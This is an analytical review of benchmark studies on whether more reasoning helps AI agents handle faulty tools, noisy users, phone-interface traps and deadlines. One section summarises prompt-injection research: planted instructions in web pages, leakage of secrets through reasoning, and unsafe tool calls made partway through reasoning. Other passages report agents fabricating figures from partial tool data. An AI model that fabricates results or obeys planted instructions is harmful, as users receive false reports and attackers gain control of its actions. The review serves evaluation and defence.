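Kraishan suggests that reasoning may help a model more with thinking of another action than with checking a returned value. The way the study scores noticing and replanning could also produce a similar pattern by itself.

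An agent that notices a fault but doesn't mention it is counted as not noticing it. A reasoning model may identify the problem in its reasoning and then make a different tool call without mentioning the fault. Kraishan does not state whether the judge had access to the reasoning text. If it had only the visible reply, the reasoning models would appear to notice less and replan more even if they had understood the fault. The non-reasoning models may also report more problems of every kind. Kraishan gives the 26.8% false alarm rate only for all models together, so readers can't check this.

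The replanning score has a different flaw. An agent that misses a silent fault usually goes on to the next step of the task, and because that step is a different action, the score counts it as replanning. If an agent instead suspects a bad value and repeats the call, the score does not count this as replanning, although the repeated call would return the correct value. A higher replanning score is therefore not necessarily better, and may partly result from noticing fewer faults.

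### Whether reasoning caused the difference

This experiment compares kinds of model, not effort levels. All the reasoning models had the same thinking budget of 2,048 tokens, and Kraishan doesn't report how many tokens they used. The robotics experiment showed that a budget alone is a poor guide to how much a model reasoned. We can't tell from these results whether 10,000 tokens of reasoning would have revealed more faults than 2,000.

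Only the Claude pair compares a single model with thinking on and off, as other researchers have done with noisy tools and users. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 had different training, as did the two Qwen models, and this may have changed how they comment on tool results. The largest effect therefore comes from a pair that differs in more than reasoning. The effect in the Claude pair depends on the method of analysis.

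DeepSeek-R1 also wrote tool calls as plain text in an average of 1.8 turns per trial, and the harness never ran those calls. This could have reduced its recovery however well it reasoned about faults. All six models are well behind the current frontier. Newer reasoning models have had more training in tool use, which may have changed how they respond to a bad result.

The recovery result is too imprecise to establish that reasoning makes no difference. The interval includes effects from a 9.3-point decrease in recovery to a 4.5-point increase. A timeout, a renamed parameter and a corrupted value each reduced recovery by only 3 to 4 points on average, so the data are consistent with reasoning fully offsetting any one of these faults, and also with it doing substantial harm. Halving the width of the interval would take roughly four times as much data, preferably from new tasks, because all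 450 pairs come from the same 24 tasks.

Some models were also so inconsistent without faults that the test could hardly detect any harm from adding one, so there was almost no measurable damage for reasoning to prevent. DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and the thinking version of Qwen3 each reached the same state in two clean runs on 10 of 24 tasks (41.7%). After a fault, they matched a clean run in 38.9%, 42.1% and 44.2% of the paired trials, respectively.

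### Telling agents to check results

Asking the agent to check its tool results did not clearly improve fault detection. In the extra trials with the Claude pair, Kraishan added an instruction to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was as expected. Detection rose by 0.6 points without thinking and 2.5 points with it, and both changes could easily be due to chance. Detection of silent faults fell from 60.6% to 59.6%, and recovery and false alarms did not change.

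A more detailed warning worked better in ToolMaze, the benchmark introduced in *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026). It has 270 simulated tools and 400 basic tasks. Nine models attempted every task without a fault and with four kinds of fault, which were explicit or silent and temporary or permanent. A temporary fault affects only the first call, so a retry fixes it. A permanent fault requires the agent to find another route or, on the 100 tasks with no other route, to stop and report the problem.

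Their warning states that tools may fail or return unexpected data, and instructs the agent to check that fields are present and values reasonable, and to stop if no tool can complete a required step. With temporary silent faults, the warning raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 6.75% to 43.25% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 5.75% to 27.75%, but MiniMax M2.7 stayed at about 9%. Even with the warning, Gemini and Claude remained far below their success rates without faults, which were 71.25% and 77.00%.

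Some of the improvement with the warning may come from agents learning that the scoring allowed them to stop. The standard ToolMaze prompt requires them to complete every part of the request and doesn't mention stopping. On the tasks with no other route, agents succeeded in only 1% to 9% of runs when an explicit fault was permanent. Permission to stop can't explain Gemini's gain on temporary faults, where the correct response was to try again.

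Zhu and colleagues' silent faults were probably easier to notice, too, because every corrupted result had to be detectable by common sense or basic logic. Examples include a negative price or a count of ten items beside an empty list. Kraishan's corrupted values were sometimes this obvious, as when a car's fuel level exceeded the size of its tank, but a stock price that is 30% too high may look normal. To detect that fault, the agent would have to call the tool again or find a second source, because more reasoning about the number would not expose it.

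*SSCBench* (2026) also addresses the problem that two agents can miss the same injected fault although only one of them had a chance to discover it. Later tool calls may return evidence against the error before the agent acts on the error, only afterward, or never. An experimenter who wants to know whether reasoning improves detection therefore has to record what evidence each agent saw.

The amount of evidence left in a damaged tool result can vary widely, even within one benchmark. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested seven models on single tool calls and found that damaged tool results lowered success more than changed tool names, reworded requests or execution errors did. When results had missing information, a human reviewer could at least partly recover the answer in all 20 mild cases, 14 of 20 moderate ones and 7 of 20 severe ones. In most of the severe cases, then,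 reading the result more carefully would not have been enough.

### Evidence from newer models

ToolMaze includes newer models than Kraishan's study does, and it confirms that silent faults are harder. With the warning in place, the nine models recovered from 81.4% of temporary explicit faults but only about 28% of temporary silent ones. Recovery means the agent carried out a valid response, such as retrying or switching to another tool, whether or not it finished the task. For permanent faults, the rates were 38.1% for explicit faults and about 18% for silent ones.

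Zhu and colleagues vary the model, the prompt and the fault, but not reasoning effort. They end by calling for slower, more deliberate reasoning, which could plausibly help, but their experiment does not test this. They also show that larger models are not much better at recovery. Among the six open-weight models, each tenfold increase in size came with 17.9 more points in clean success but only 4.9 more in recovery.

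In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) removed chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts or answers. Their agents worked on 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, and faced one of nine kinds of fault. The researchers compared each final answer with the correct one. Across 2,100 runs with faults, using four models, 45.6% of answers were correct, 37.1% admitted failure or gave no result, and 17.3% stated something false or unsupported as fact. Removing chain of thought raised the rate of these fabrications by 8.3 percentage points.

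Kaynar and colleagues conclude that reasoning protects agents from accepting bad data. This need not conflict with Kraishan's result, since an agent may say less about a suspicious value and still avoid using it. Scoring the agent's comments would miss this, so the final answer is a better measure of whether reasoning reduces harm from faults. However, removing written chain of thought is not the same as lowering an effort setting.

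Their other results suggest why checking matters. Agents fabricated answers in 38.3% of runs in which a tool was set to return only part of the data, compared with 15.3% of runs in which the system denied them permission. In 91% of runs with partial or malformed data, they repeated the faulty call no more than once. One agent received half of the sales records, added them up and reported $32,000 as the total, but the correct total was $48,750.

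An outside check reduced these errors. Kaynar and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, monitor each run after the first error, and used ordinary code to compare figures in the final answer with the tools' output. Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and fabrications fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Besides more reasoning, this setup adds a more capable model and a second chance to answer.

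High effort also does not guarantee that an agent will question the information it receives. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) removed, added or falsified information in the user's request, the written procedures, the earlier context or the tool descriptions, then tested ten recent models on the altered tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both ran at maximum reasoning effort. On professional tasks in banking, consulting and law, Flash's score fell from 88.0 to 47.0, while Pro's fell from 84.0 to 80.3.

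Xu and colleagues then read 30 of Flash's failures on tasks it had completed without the change. They examined the full reasoning, whereas Kraishan's judge may have seen only the visible replies. In 27 of the 30, the model never mentioned that anything might be wrong, and in 13 its first error was to accept a false value and carry it forward. These cases show that a model can reason at its highest setting without considering that its information might be false. The sample included only failures, so it can't be used to estimate how often Flash notices a problem. Xu and colleagues also didn't test a lower setting, so lower effort might have been worse or no different.

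## Noisy tools and users: agents with thinking switched on and off

Only one of Kraishan's three pairs compared a single model with thinking on and off. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report seven such pairs in *AgentNoiseBench*, which tests agents with confusing users as well as faulty tools. They conclude that thinking models are mostly less robust than non-thinking ones, but these pairs do not support this. With thinking on, most of the models scored higher under noise and lost about as many points to it as with thinking off.

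### How AgentNoiseBench adds noise

Wang and colleagues ran 24 models on tasks from existing benchmarks: customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, delivery and in-store tasks from VitaBench, and search questions whose answers combine facts from several documents. The search questions involve no user, so they receive only tool noise.

The categories of noise come from logs of real conversations between users and agents. Users may give vague or contradictory instructions, add irrelevant details, change the subject or test the limits of what the agent knows. Tools may fail, leave out data, return wrong data, add misleading remarks or bury the answer in useless output. In one example, a traveller asks how many suitcases a booking allows. In the contradictory version, the traveller also says they think it is either one or three. The correct booking record lists one bag, and the wrong record lists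 three. The misleading record lists the correct number but adds a note that passengers on similar routes can often bring extra bags for free.

A language model writes the noise, following a prompt that Wang and colleagues tuned against a reference agent. They name OpenAI's reasoning model o3 as the example. They looked for the prompt, θ, that hurt the reference agent most while leaving the task solvable:

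θ* = argmax L(A, G(x; θ)), subject to G(x; θ) leaving the task solvable

Here x is a user message or tool result, G(x; θ) is its noisy version, A is the reference agent and L is its loss in performance. The prompt was then fixed and used for every model.

The results show little sign that tuning the noise against a reasoning model made the test unfair to reasoning models, although such tuning could select for noise that confuses them. Under tool noise on τ²-bench, o3, a reasoning model, kept 81% of its score without noise, a larger share than any other model.

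It is harder to tell whether every noisy task stayed solvable. Failed calls hurt performance more than any other kind of tool noise, although in other studies agents handled explicit errors more easily than silent ones. On HotpotQA, one of the two sets of search questions, GLM-4.6 without thinking fell from 41% to 5% when calls failed. If calls kept failing however often the agent searched, it may have had no way to find the answer.

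### A score that also requires a valid trajectory

An agent can reach the right result by luck after being misled. Wang and colleagues therefore define a stricter score, in which a run succeeds only if its outcome is correct and every step was valid:

strict success = (step 1 valid) × (step 2 valid) × … × (last step valid) × (outcome correct)

Each term is 1 or 0, so one invalid step makes the whole run a failure. This catches an agent that books the right flight for a wrong reason. But it also fails an agent that believes a false tool result, then discovers and corrects the mistake, and a robustness test should reward that recovery.

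The strict score may also penalize long runs. If each step had an independent 99% chance of being valid, 90% of 10-step runs would have no invalid steps, but only 74% of 30-step runs would. A setting that makes an agent check its work more often could therefore lower its strict score even if the checks improved its results. The main results appear to use ordinary success, averaged over four trials per task, so this should not affect the comparison of thinking and non-thinking models.

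### The claim about thinking models

Wang and colleagues report that thinking models had lower robustness scores in most scenarios, though not in delivery tasks. They define robustness as the relative change in a metric from clean to noisy runs. For success rates, this is (S − C) / C, where C is the clean rate and S is the noisy rate. It equals retention minus 1, so both measures rank models in the same order. Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate, for example, fell from 71% to 48% without thinking, a relative change of −32%, and from 73% to 57% with thinking, a change of −22%.

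The definition also covers the number of tokens and steps, and Wang and colleagues do not say which metric they compared the two groups on. If they used success rates, their main table contradicts the claim. On τ²-bench with tool noise, average retention was 69% for the thinking models and 62% for the others. The thinking group also had higher average retention under user noise on τ²-bench and under both kinds of noise on VitaBench. It did worse only on search, with 78% against 82%.

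They base their explanation for the supposed weakness on reading trajectories. Reasoning models, they write, often treat noise as an important clue and build an elaborate argument to explain it. In the baggage example, a model might read the note about similar routes and conclude that a second suitcase is free. They attribute this to developers removing most noise from training data, which teaches models to expect every detail to mean something.

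This surely happens sometimes, but they do not report how often. Reading trajectories also can't show that thinking caused the error, because a non-thinking model may accept the same false clue without writing down why. Some of their other findings suggest that the problem is not specific to thinking. For most models, noise did the most damage in the middle of a run, across different reasoning strategies. They also measured entropy, the model's uncertainty about what to write next, in 50 trajectories. Under tool noise, it stayed relatively high from the middle of the run onward, whereas a model that had settled on an explanation for the noise might be expected to become more certain.

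### The same models with and without thinking

Seven models appear in both the thinking and the non-thinking group. The table shows their results on τ²-bench under tool noise, first with thinking off and then with it on.

| Model | Clean | Tool noise | Absolute drop (points) | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56%, 58% | 31%, 31% | 25, 27 | 55%, 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59%, 60% | 37%, 37% | 22, 23 | 63%, 62% |
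| Qwen3-Max | 57%, 87% | 34%, 56% | 23, 31 | 60%, 64% |
| GLM-4.5 | 62%, 70% | 42%, 49% | 20, 21 | 68%, 70% |
| GLM-4.6 | 74%, 75% | 48%, 56% | 26, 19 | 65%, 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65%, 69% | 41%, 46% | 24, 23 | 63%, 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71%, 73% | 48%, 57% | 23, 16 | 68%, 78% |

Thinking raises retention, the share of its clean score that a model keeps under noise, in five of the seven pairs, but it reduces the number of points lost in only three. The two measures give different results for Qwen3-Max and GLM-4.5, whose clean scores are considerably higher with thinking. Qwen3-Max loses 31 points with thinking and 23 without, but it keeps a slightly larger share of its score with thinking because it starts from 87% instead of 57%.

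The next table extends the comparison to the other benchmarks. For each measure, it shows in how many of the seven pairs thinking gave the better result.

| Benchmark and noise | Higher noisy score | Higher retention | Higher odds ratio | Smaller drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, tool | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| τ²-bench, user | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| VitaBench, tool | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| VitaBench, user | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
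| Search, tool | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Total out of 35 | 25 | 19 | 14 | 8 |

Measured by retention, which is closest to Wang and colleagues' definition of robustness, thinking made agents more robust in 19 comparisons and less robust in 15, with one tie. Their claim that thinking models are mostly less robust therefore does not hold for matched pairs. Absolute drop gives their claim more support, since it was larger with thinking in 19 comparisons, smaller in 8 and equal in 8, but most of these differences are tiny. Averaged over all 35 comparisons, noise lowered scores by 11.5 points with thinking off and 12.0 with it on.

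The clearest difference was in the noisy score, which was higher with thinking in 25 comparisons, lower in 4 and equal in 6, with an average gain of 4.7 points. Qwen3-Max accounts for more than half of that gain, and without it the average is 2.6 points. Thinking raised Qwen3-Max's clean τ²-bench score by 30 points and the other models' by 1 to 8, so the two versions of Qwen3-Max may differ in more than whether thinking is on.

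Gemini 2.5 Pro's results, by contrast, differ by at most one point between thinking off and on in every condition, clean or noisy. The switch may have barely changed how much the model reasoned, as happened with the thinking budgets in the robotics experiment. Leaving out both models still does not support the claim, because thinking raises retention in 14 of the remaining 25 comparisons.

### How much weight the results can bear

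Many of the gaps between pairs are no larger than the reported variation between runs, which is mostly 1 to 4 points. Wang and colleagues also used only a quarter of the tasks in τ²-bench and VitaBench. Every clean score on the airline tasks is a multiple of 1/48, which fits 12 tasks run four times each. With 12 tasks, an agent's airline score would change by about 8 points if it always solved one task in one condition and never in the other.

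The detailed results for each scenario contain larger discrepancies. On VitaBench's delivery tasks, Qwen3-Max without thinking has a clean score of 27.0% in the user-noise table but 47.5% in the tool-noise table. For o3, the clean scores are 39.0% and 53.7%, respectively. o3 scored 56.0% under user noise with irrelevant details, so the noise seems to have either raised its score by 17 points or made almost no difference, depending on which clean score is right.

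On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the other set of search questions, two DeepSeek models and GPT-3.5 Turbo have identical scores in all six conditions, which is almost certainly a copying error. These problems are in the February 2026 preprint of *AgentNoiseBench*. The paper later appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference, and the final version may correct them.

The results by type of noise also vary too much to show where thinking helps. When search calls failed on HotpotQA, GLM-4.6 kept 58% of its clean score with thinking and 12% without. When they failed on 2WikiMultiHopQA, it kept 43% with thinking and 55% without. The two benchmarks have similar questions, so a real benefit of thinking against failed searches should not reverse between them.

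These data therefore cannot rule out that thinking makes agents modestly more or less robust to noise. They do suggest that any added fragility is too small to cancel thinking's usual advantage.

### Phone agents under unexpected conditions

A later experiment with a different kind of agent gives a similar result. *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces AnTrap, a benchmark of 236 tasks on simulated Android phones. The agents look at screenshots and then tap, swipe or type. In each stressed run, the harness adds one of ten kinds of trap.

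Some traps change the phone, for example by opening a pop-up or returning to the home screen. Others alter what the agent sees by blurring part of the screen, changing the label on a button or showing an old screenshot. The harness can also move a tap by 20 to 50 pixels or ignore every command for several steps. It gives stressed runs 15% more steps and places each trap in the first 80% of the original step budget, so the agent has time to recover.

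Human testers completed 94.1% of the tasks without traps and an average of 93.4% with the traps that could be applied to people. All 16 models that Gan and colleagues tested scored lower on average with traps.

Four of the models come in an "instruct" version and a "thinking" version, released as separate models like Kraishan's DeepSeek and Qwen pairs. The table gives the instruct version's result first, then the thinking version's. The score with traps is the average over all ten kinds.

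| Model | No trap | With traps | Absolute drop (points) | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 68.2%, 69.5% | 62.4%, 62.4% | 5.8, 7.1 | 91%, 90% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 64.8%, 66.1% | 60.5%, 61.7% | 4.3, 4.4 | 93%, 93% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 54.7%, 57.2% | 45.8%, 48.4% | 8.9, 8.8 | 84%, 85% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 52.1%, 62.7% | 46.3%, 56.6% | 5.8, 6.1 | 89%, 90% |

Qwen3-VL-8B scores about 10 points higher with thinking, both with traps and without, so thinking does not reduce the number of points it loses to traps. In the other three pairs, the thinking version leads by only 1 to 3 points without traps, and the larger GUI-Owl model's lead disappears when traps are added. Within each pair, the two versions' drops differ by at most 1.3 points. A trap-free score from 236 tasks has a standard error of about 3 points, so differences this small are weak evidence. Gan and colleagues reasonably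 conclude that thinking raises general performance without improving robustness.

Results vary more between traps than the averages show. When one trap repeatedly pressed the phone's Back button, Qwen3-VL-8B's score fell by 25.8 points with thinking and 4.2 without. If that trap is excluded, the thinking version loses an average of 3.9 points and the instruct version 6.0, so this one trap reverses which version loses more on average. Thinking does not make all agents more vulnerable to this trap, since both GUI-Owl models scored about 7 points higher under it with thinking than without.

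Two other traps give mixed evidence for the idea that thinking models explain false information away. When the harness showed an old screenshot, the thinking version lost more points than the instruct version in all four pairs, for example 16.1 against 6.8 for Qwen3-VL-4B. A model that reasons from an outdated picture may build a longer plan on it. But when the harness changed the labels on buttons, the thinking version lost less in three of the four pairs. With ten traps and only four pairs, some patterns like these will appear by chance, so the old-screenshot effect needs replication before anyone relies on it.

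The scoring also hides some failures, because a task counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. A user whose agent gets one attempt would probably see larger losses than AnTrap reports.

Training on the traps helped more than thinking did for at least some of them. Gan and colleagues trained GUI-Owl-7B by rewarding it for completing tasks. Its success rate with pop-ups rose from 43.2% to 54.2% after training with pop-ups, but only to 45.3% after the same kind of training without traps. Training with the trap that presses Back raised success on that trap by less than a point, from 35.6% to 36.4%. Gan and colleagues suggest that agents need to reason over more of their history to escape such loops. This is plausible, but the failure of one training method does not show that reasoning would succeed.

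### Hostile text in what an agent reads

The noise in these benchmarks is not meant to steer the agent toward a particular action, unlike instructions that an attacker plants in a web page or document in the hope that the agent will follow them instead of the user's request. More reasoning has helped agents resist such instructions in several tests, perhaps because the model can apply a clear rule to obey the user and ignore commands in the material. An agent has no similar rule for recognizing that a price or a baggage allowance is wrong.

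In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, at different amounts of reasoning. They gave the models questions along with web pages that contained both the answer and planted instructions. As the models reasoned more, the attacks' success rate fell to zero in most settings, although the researchers had not trained the models against them. But in their wider set of tests, more reasoning did not reliably help when the rules were ambiguous, as with requests for information that has both harmless and harmful uses. Some attacks also became more successful at first as reasoning increased from a very low level.

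Six months later, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same benefit in open-weight models. They set thinking budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens, cutting the reasoning off at the budget and prompting the model to continue if it stopped early. Over that range, QwQ-32B went from ignoring about 35% of planted instructions to ignoring about 75%. The researchers credit much of the improvement to their prompts, which explicitly told the models not to follow instructions in the data. Resistance to openly harmful requests hardly changed with the budget.

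Wu and colleagues also found that the more a model reasoned, the more likely its reasoning was to contain something an attacker wanted, such as a secret from its instructions. Hiding the reasoning from users reduces that risk, but it does not help if the model can call tools while it reasons. They simulated this by telling models that they could make calls partway through their reasoning. As its reasoning budget rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens, Phi-4-reasoning went from avoiding unsafe calls in 100% of cases to avoiding them in about 87%.

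The simulation resembles a working agent more closely than a test that grades only the final answer does, but the models had not been built to call tools in this way. Agents trained to use tools between stretches of reasoning may behave differently. Tests of these agents should check every call as well as the final answer, because an agent can't take back an email it sent partway through its reasoning, even if it later recognizes the attack.

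## Environments that do not wait: effort and time pressure in Gaia2

In nearly all the experiments so far, the environment, such as a renamed tool or a misleading booking record, did not change while the model reasoned. An inbox or a live auction can change in that time. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark from Meta in which the clock keeps running while the model generates text. Raising GPT-5 from low to high effort improved its scores on five of the seven kinds of task and lowered them on the other two. At high effort, it failed every run on tasks that depend on timing.

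### How the clock works

Gaia2 simulates a smartphone whose 12 apps, including email, a calendar and a taxi service, give the agent 101 tools. Its 800 basic scenarios form five groups of 160, called splits:

- Execution: change many records, such as the ages of all contacts aged 24 or younger.
- Search: combine facts from several apps to answer a question.
- Ambiguity: notice that a request is impossible or unclear, and tell the user.
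- Adaptability: revise a plan when, for example, a friend replies with a different time.
- Time: act at a set moment, or as soon as something happens.

Two more splits reuse a subset of 160 scenarios called Gaia2-mini. The noise split adds tool failures and irrelevant events. In the Agent2Agent split, other agents run the apps, so the main agent has to message them instead of calling the tools itself.

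*ARE* (Andrews, Benhalloum and colleagues, 2025) describes the platform that runs the simulation. The harness stops the simulated clock when it sends a request to the model, measures how long the reply takes and then moves the clock forward by that amount. A server outage therefore does not advance the clock, but slow reasoning does. Events scheduled for that interval take place, and the agent learns of them only when its next step begins.

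In one time scenario, the user asks the agent to message colleagues about who will order a cab, and to order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes. The scoring program accepts an action up to 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late, so the agent has to place the order between 175 and 205 seconds after sending the messages. When the user wants something done immediately after an event, the agent has about 27 seconds. It makes one tool call per step, so a purchase that takes three steps allows an average of only nine seconds for each.

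### GPT-5 at three effort levels

The table shows the percentage of runs in which GPT-5 succeeded, with three runs of each scenario.

| Split | Minimal | Low | High | Change from low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | 31.9 | 52.7 | 69.2 | +16.5 |
| Search | 26.2 | 64.2 | 79.6 | +15.4 |
| Ambiguity | 20.6 | 39.6 | 51.9 | +12.3 |
| Adaptability | 19.2 | 30.2 | 40.4 | +10.2 |
| Noise | 13.1 | 28.3 | 35.4 | +7.1 |
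| Agent2Agent | 11.5 | 24.6 | 17.9 | −6.7 |
| Time | 5.2 | 2.3 | 0.0 | −2.3 |

The standard error of each score is at most 2.3 points. It is calculated as if the three runs of a scenario were independent, so it understates the uncertainty about new scenarios. Even so, the gains on the first four splits are far too large to be due to chance. The changes on noise and Agent2Agent are probably real but less certain.

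On the time split, GPT-5 succeeded in 25 of 480 runs at minimal effort, 11 at low and none at high. The loss looks small in percentage points only because every model in the study scored low on this split, with none above 8.5%.

Froger and colleagues do not explain the loss on Agent2Agent. Slow reasoning is one possible cause, because the agents that run the apps use the same model as the main agent, and their reasoning takes time too. The time scenarios in this split cannot account for the loss alone. If they make up a fifth of the split, failing all of them would lower GPT-5's score by only about half a point compared with low effort. Claude Sonnet 4's score on this split rose from 27.9% to 32.5% when the researchers turned thinking on, so reasoning does not always harm collaboration. Running GPT-5 on the same scenarios with the clock stopped would show how much of the loss comes from delay.

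Delay can matter even when a task has no deadline. Andrews and colleagues report that GPT-5 at high effort lost about 10 points on execution and 20 on search when they capped runs at 30 minutes. That would put its search score at about 60%, below the 64.2% it scored at low effort without the cap. They don't report a capped score for low effort, which might also have fallen, but a time limit could erase most or all of the benefit of high effort on search.

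### Slow reasoning and poor judgment of time

An agent can miss a deadline because it reasons too slowly or because it misjudges when to act. To separate these causes, Froger and colleagues repeated the time split in an "instant" mode, in which every action takes one simulated second no matter how long the model reasons.

| Model | Normal clock | Instant mode |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 0.0% | 34.4% |
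| Claude Sonnet 4, no thinking | 8.1% | 26.7% |

GPT-5 completed 34.4% of the timing scenarios in instant mode, where its reasoning took almost no simulated time, but none under the normal clock. Its instant-mode score is not far below its 40.4% on adaptability, which suggests that it can understand timing tasks. Sonnet 4 kept about 30% of its instant-mode score under the normal clock, so GPT-5 went from leading it by 7.7 points to trailing it by 8.1.

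Slow generation can't explain the 65.6% of runs that GPT-5 failed in instant mode. Some of those failures may reflect poor judgment of time, but others may be ordinary mistakes, such as messaging the wrong person. An agent limited to one tool call per step may also be unable to complete the scenarios that require several actions at almost the same moment.

Instant mode also hides an agent's failure to allow for its own reasoning time. Suppose an agent needs 40 seconds to reason before it orders the cab. If it waits the full three minutes and then starts reasoning, it orders at 220 seconds and fails. An agent that knew its own speed could wait only 140 seconds and order on time. The simulated phone has a tool that gives the current time, so the agent could measure its own delays. Instant mode removes the need to plan for these delays, so the gain from 0.0% to 34.4% combines the effect of being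 slow with the effect of not allowing for it. When the agent has to respond to an event it cannot predict, such planning helps little, and the agent has to be faster to respond on time.

GPT-5 may well lack this foresight. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) tested the model's duration estimates on 68 tasks at four effort levels. The estimates were more accurate at higher effort, but apparently only because the longer reasoning brought the actual times closer to human times. The researchers conclude that the model cannot predict how much it will reason or convert that reasoning into seconds.

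Froger and colleagues also tested whether limiting agents to one tool call per step lowered their scores. When they let GPT-5 at low effort make several calls at once, its time scenarios took 207 seconds less on average, but its score fell from 2.3% to 1.0%. They conclude that the agents are limited mainly by the models' abilities, such as planning around time. For GPT-5 at high effort, the instant-mode result points more directly to speed as the limit. Parallel calls may have saved time where it didn't matter, since an agent that finishes sooner overall can still miss a particular 30-second window.

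The harness may also have made reasoning models needlessly slow. It discarded each step's reasoning before the next step, so an agent that had worked out a plan might have to work it out again. Froger and colleagues acknowledge that this may not suit GPT-5 or Claude. Thinking did not hurt Claude Sonnet 4 on the time split, where it scored 8.5% with thinking and 8.1% without. Sonnet wrote more per step with thinking on but took fewer steps, which may have offset the delay.

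### What the noise split can show

High effort raised GPT-5's score under noise by 7.1 points, but we would need noise-free scores on the same scenarios to show that it also reduced the drop caused by noise.

Andrews and colleagues explain that the noise split draws on all five basic splits, so the correct clean score is the one on Gaia2-mini without noise, not the adaptability score, even though the paper's example of a noise task is an adaptability task with faults added. Froger and colleagues report the Gaia2-mini score without noise for only one model, Claude Sonnet 4.

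| Noise level | None | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 on Gaia2-mini | 31.2% | 35.0% | 23.8% | 8.1% |

The main noise split uses medium noise, in which each tool call has a 10% chance of failing and ten irrelevant events occur per minute. This noise lowered Sonnet's score by 7.4 points. The published results don't include a clean Gaia2-mini score for GPT-5, so they can't be used to compute the interaction between effort and noise.

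Averaging the five basic splits would not be a safe substitute for GPT-5's missing clean scores on Gaia2-mini. For Sonnet, that average is 37.6%, about 6 points above its actual clean score on the subset, and that error is nearly as large as the effect of the noise. Sonnet's loss from noise is also uncertain. It could be 3.5 or 7.4 points, because Sonnet scored 27.7% in the main noise results but 23.8% in this test, apparently at the same setting. Running GPT-5 on the clean subset three times at both low and high effort would supply the missing scores and take 960 runs.

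Slower agents also face more noise in the noise split. Irrelevant events follow the simulated clock, so an agent that takes 6 seconds per step encounters about one event per step, while one that takes 30 seconds encounters about five, though agents receive notifications for only some kinds of event. GPT-5 therefore probably encountered more distractions at high effort than at low effort, yet it still gained 7.1 points.

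### Newer models under three clocks

GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and later models are more capable. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Realtime-Bench*, tested newer ones on 50 tasks in which the situation keeps changing, such as winning an online auction or steering a snake towards apples. They ran six models at low and high effort under each of three clocks. The paused clock stops while the model reasons, and the wall clock advances by the actual delay. The token clock charges every model at the same rate, regardless of how fast its server is:

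delay in seconds = tokens generated before the action / 64

A model that writes 640 tokens before it acts therefore acts ten seconds late. The table shows the share of tasks that two of the models completed at high effort.

| Model | Paused clock | Token clock | Wall clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 30% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70% | 34% | 24% |

Opus 5 scores 40 points lower when the clock advances at a fixed rate per token than when the clock is paused. It loses another 16 points under the wall clock, probably because its actual delays were longer than the fixed rate implies. With 50 tasks, those 16 points are only eight tasks, so chance may explain part of the difference. The much larger drop from the paused clock shows that newer models still struggle to act on time.

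Higher effort raised success for all six models when the clock paused while they reasoned, but had mixed effects when the clock kept running. In a comparison of 12 models with the clock running, GPT-6 Astra at high effort was the most reliable, though it succeeded on all three attempts at only 36% of tasks.

The time limits may be too tight for people on some of these tasks. Human testers completed 72.0% of the games but only 7.3% of the web tasks, compared with 52.2% for Astra. Tang and colleagues suggest that people needed longer to understand unfamiliar rules. Their web tasks may therefore test reading speed as much as timing.

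### When reasoning costs the thing that is scarce

These results suggest that the effect of more reasoning depends on whether the stress removes information or limits time. Reasoning can help an agent recover lost information, such as a tool's new name, but it also uses up time, which is scarce under a deadline. More effort can therefore help a model with one kind of stress and hurt it with another, as happened with GPT-5 on noise and time. An average over both kinds, such as Gaia2's overall score, hides these opposite effects.

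Under a deadline, an answer has to be both right and on time. An evaluator might measure the average quality of a model's answers and the share that arrive on time separately, then multiply the two. *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) shows that this can mislead, because a model often reasons longest on the cases where reasoning helps most, so a deadline tends to remove its best answers.

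Let t be the share of valid answers that arrive on time, and let v(late) and v(on time) be the average value of late and on-time answers, compared with what the system would do without an answer. If every answer is valid, multiplying the on-time share by the average value overstates the benefit by:

t × (1 − t) × (v(late) − v(on time))

In the researchers' example, half the answers arrive on time. Those have an average value of 0.05, and the late ones would have averaged 0.35. The average across all answers is 0.20, so multiplying it by the on-time rate predicts a benefit of 0.10. The system actually receives half of 0.05, or 0.025. The formula gives the difference, 0.075.

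They tested this with Claude Haiku 5.5 on simulated laboratory decisions about whether to accept or reject a sample. Each test was a single decision, not a long agent run. If no answer arrived by the deadline, the system rejected the sample. Accepting a good sample earned 1 point, accepting a bad one lost 1, and rejecting a sample earned 0, before tiny deductions for work.

When the model had no deadline and could also ask for more work on the sample, thinking reduced its average loss relative to the best possible decision from 0.268 to 0.057. With a 2.1-second deadline, thinking answers that arrived on time were worth about 0.05 on average, while late ones would have been worth about 0.25. Answers with more than 400 thinking tokens would have been worth 0.53, but all of them were late. In that comparison, thinking delivered less than half the benefit of answering directly. A repeat with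 300 new decisions confirmed that separate figures overstate the value of thinking, but it did not confirm that direct answers were better overall.

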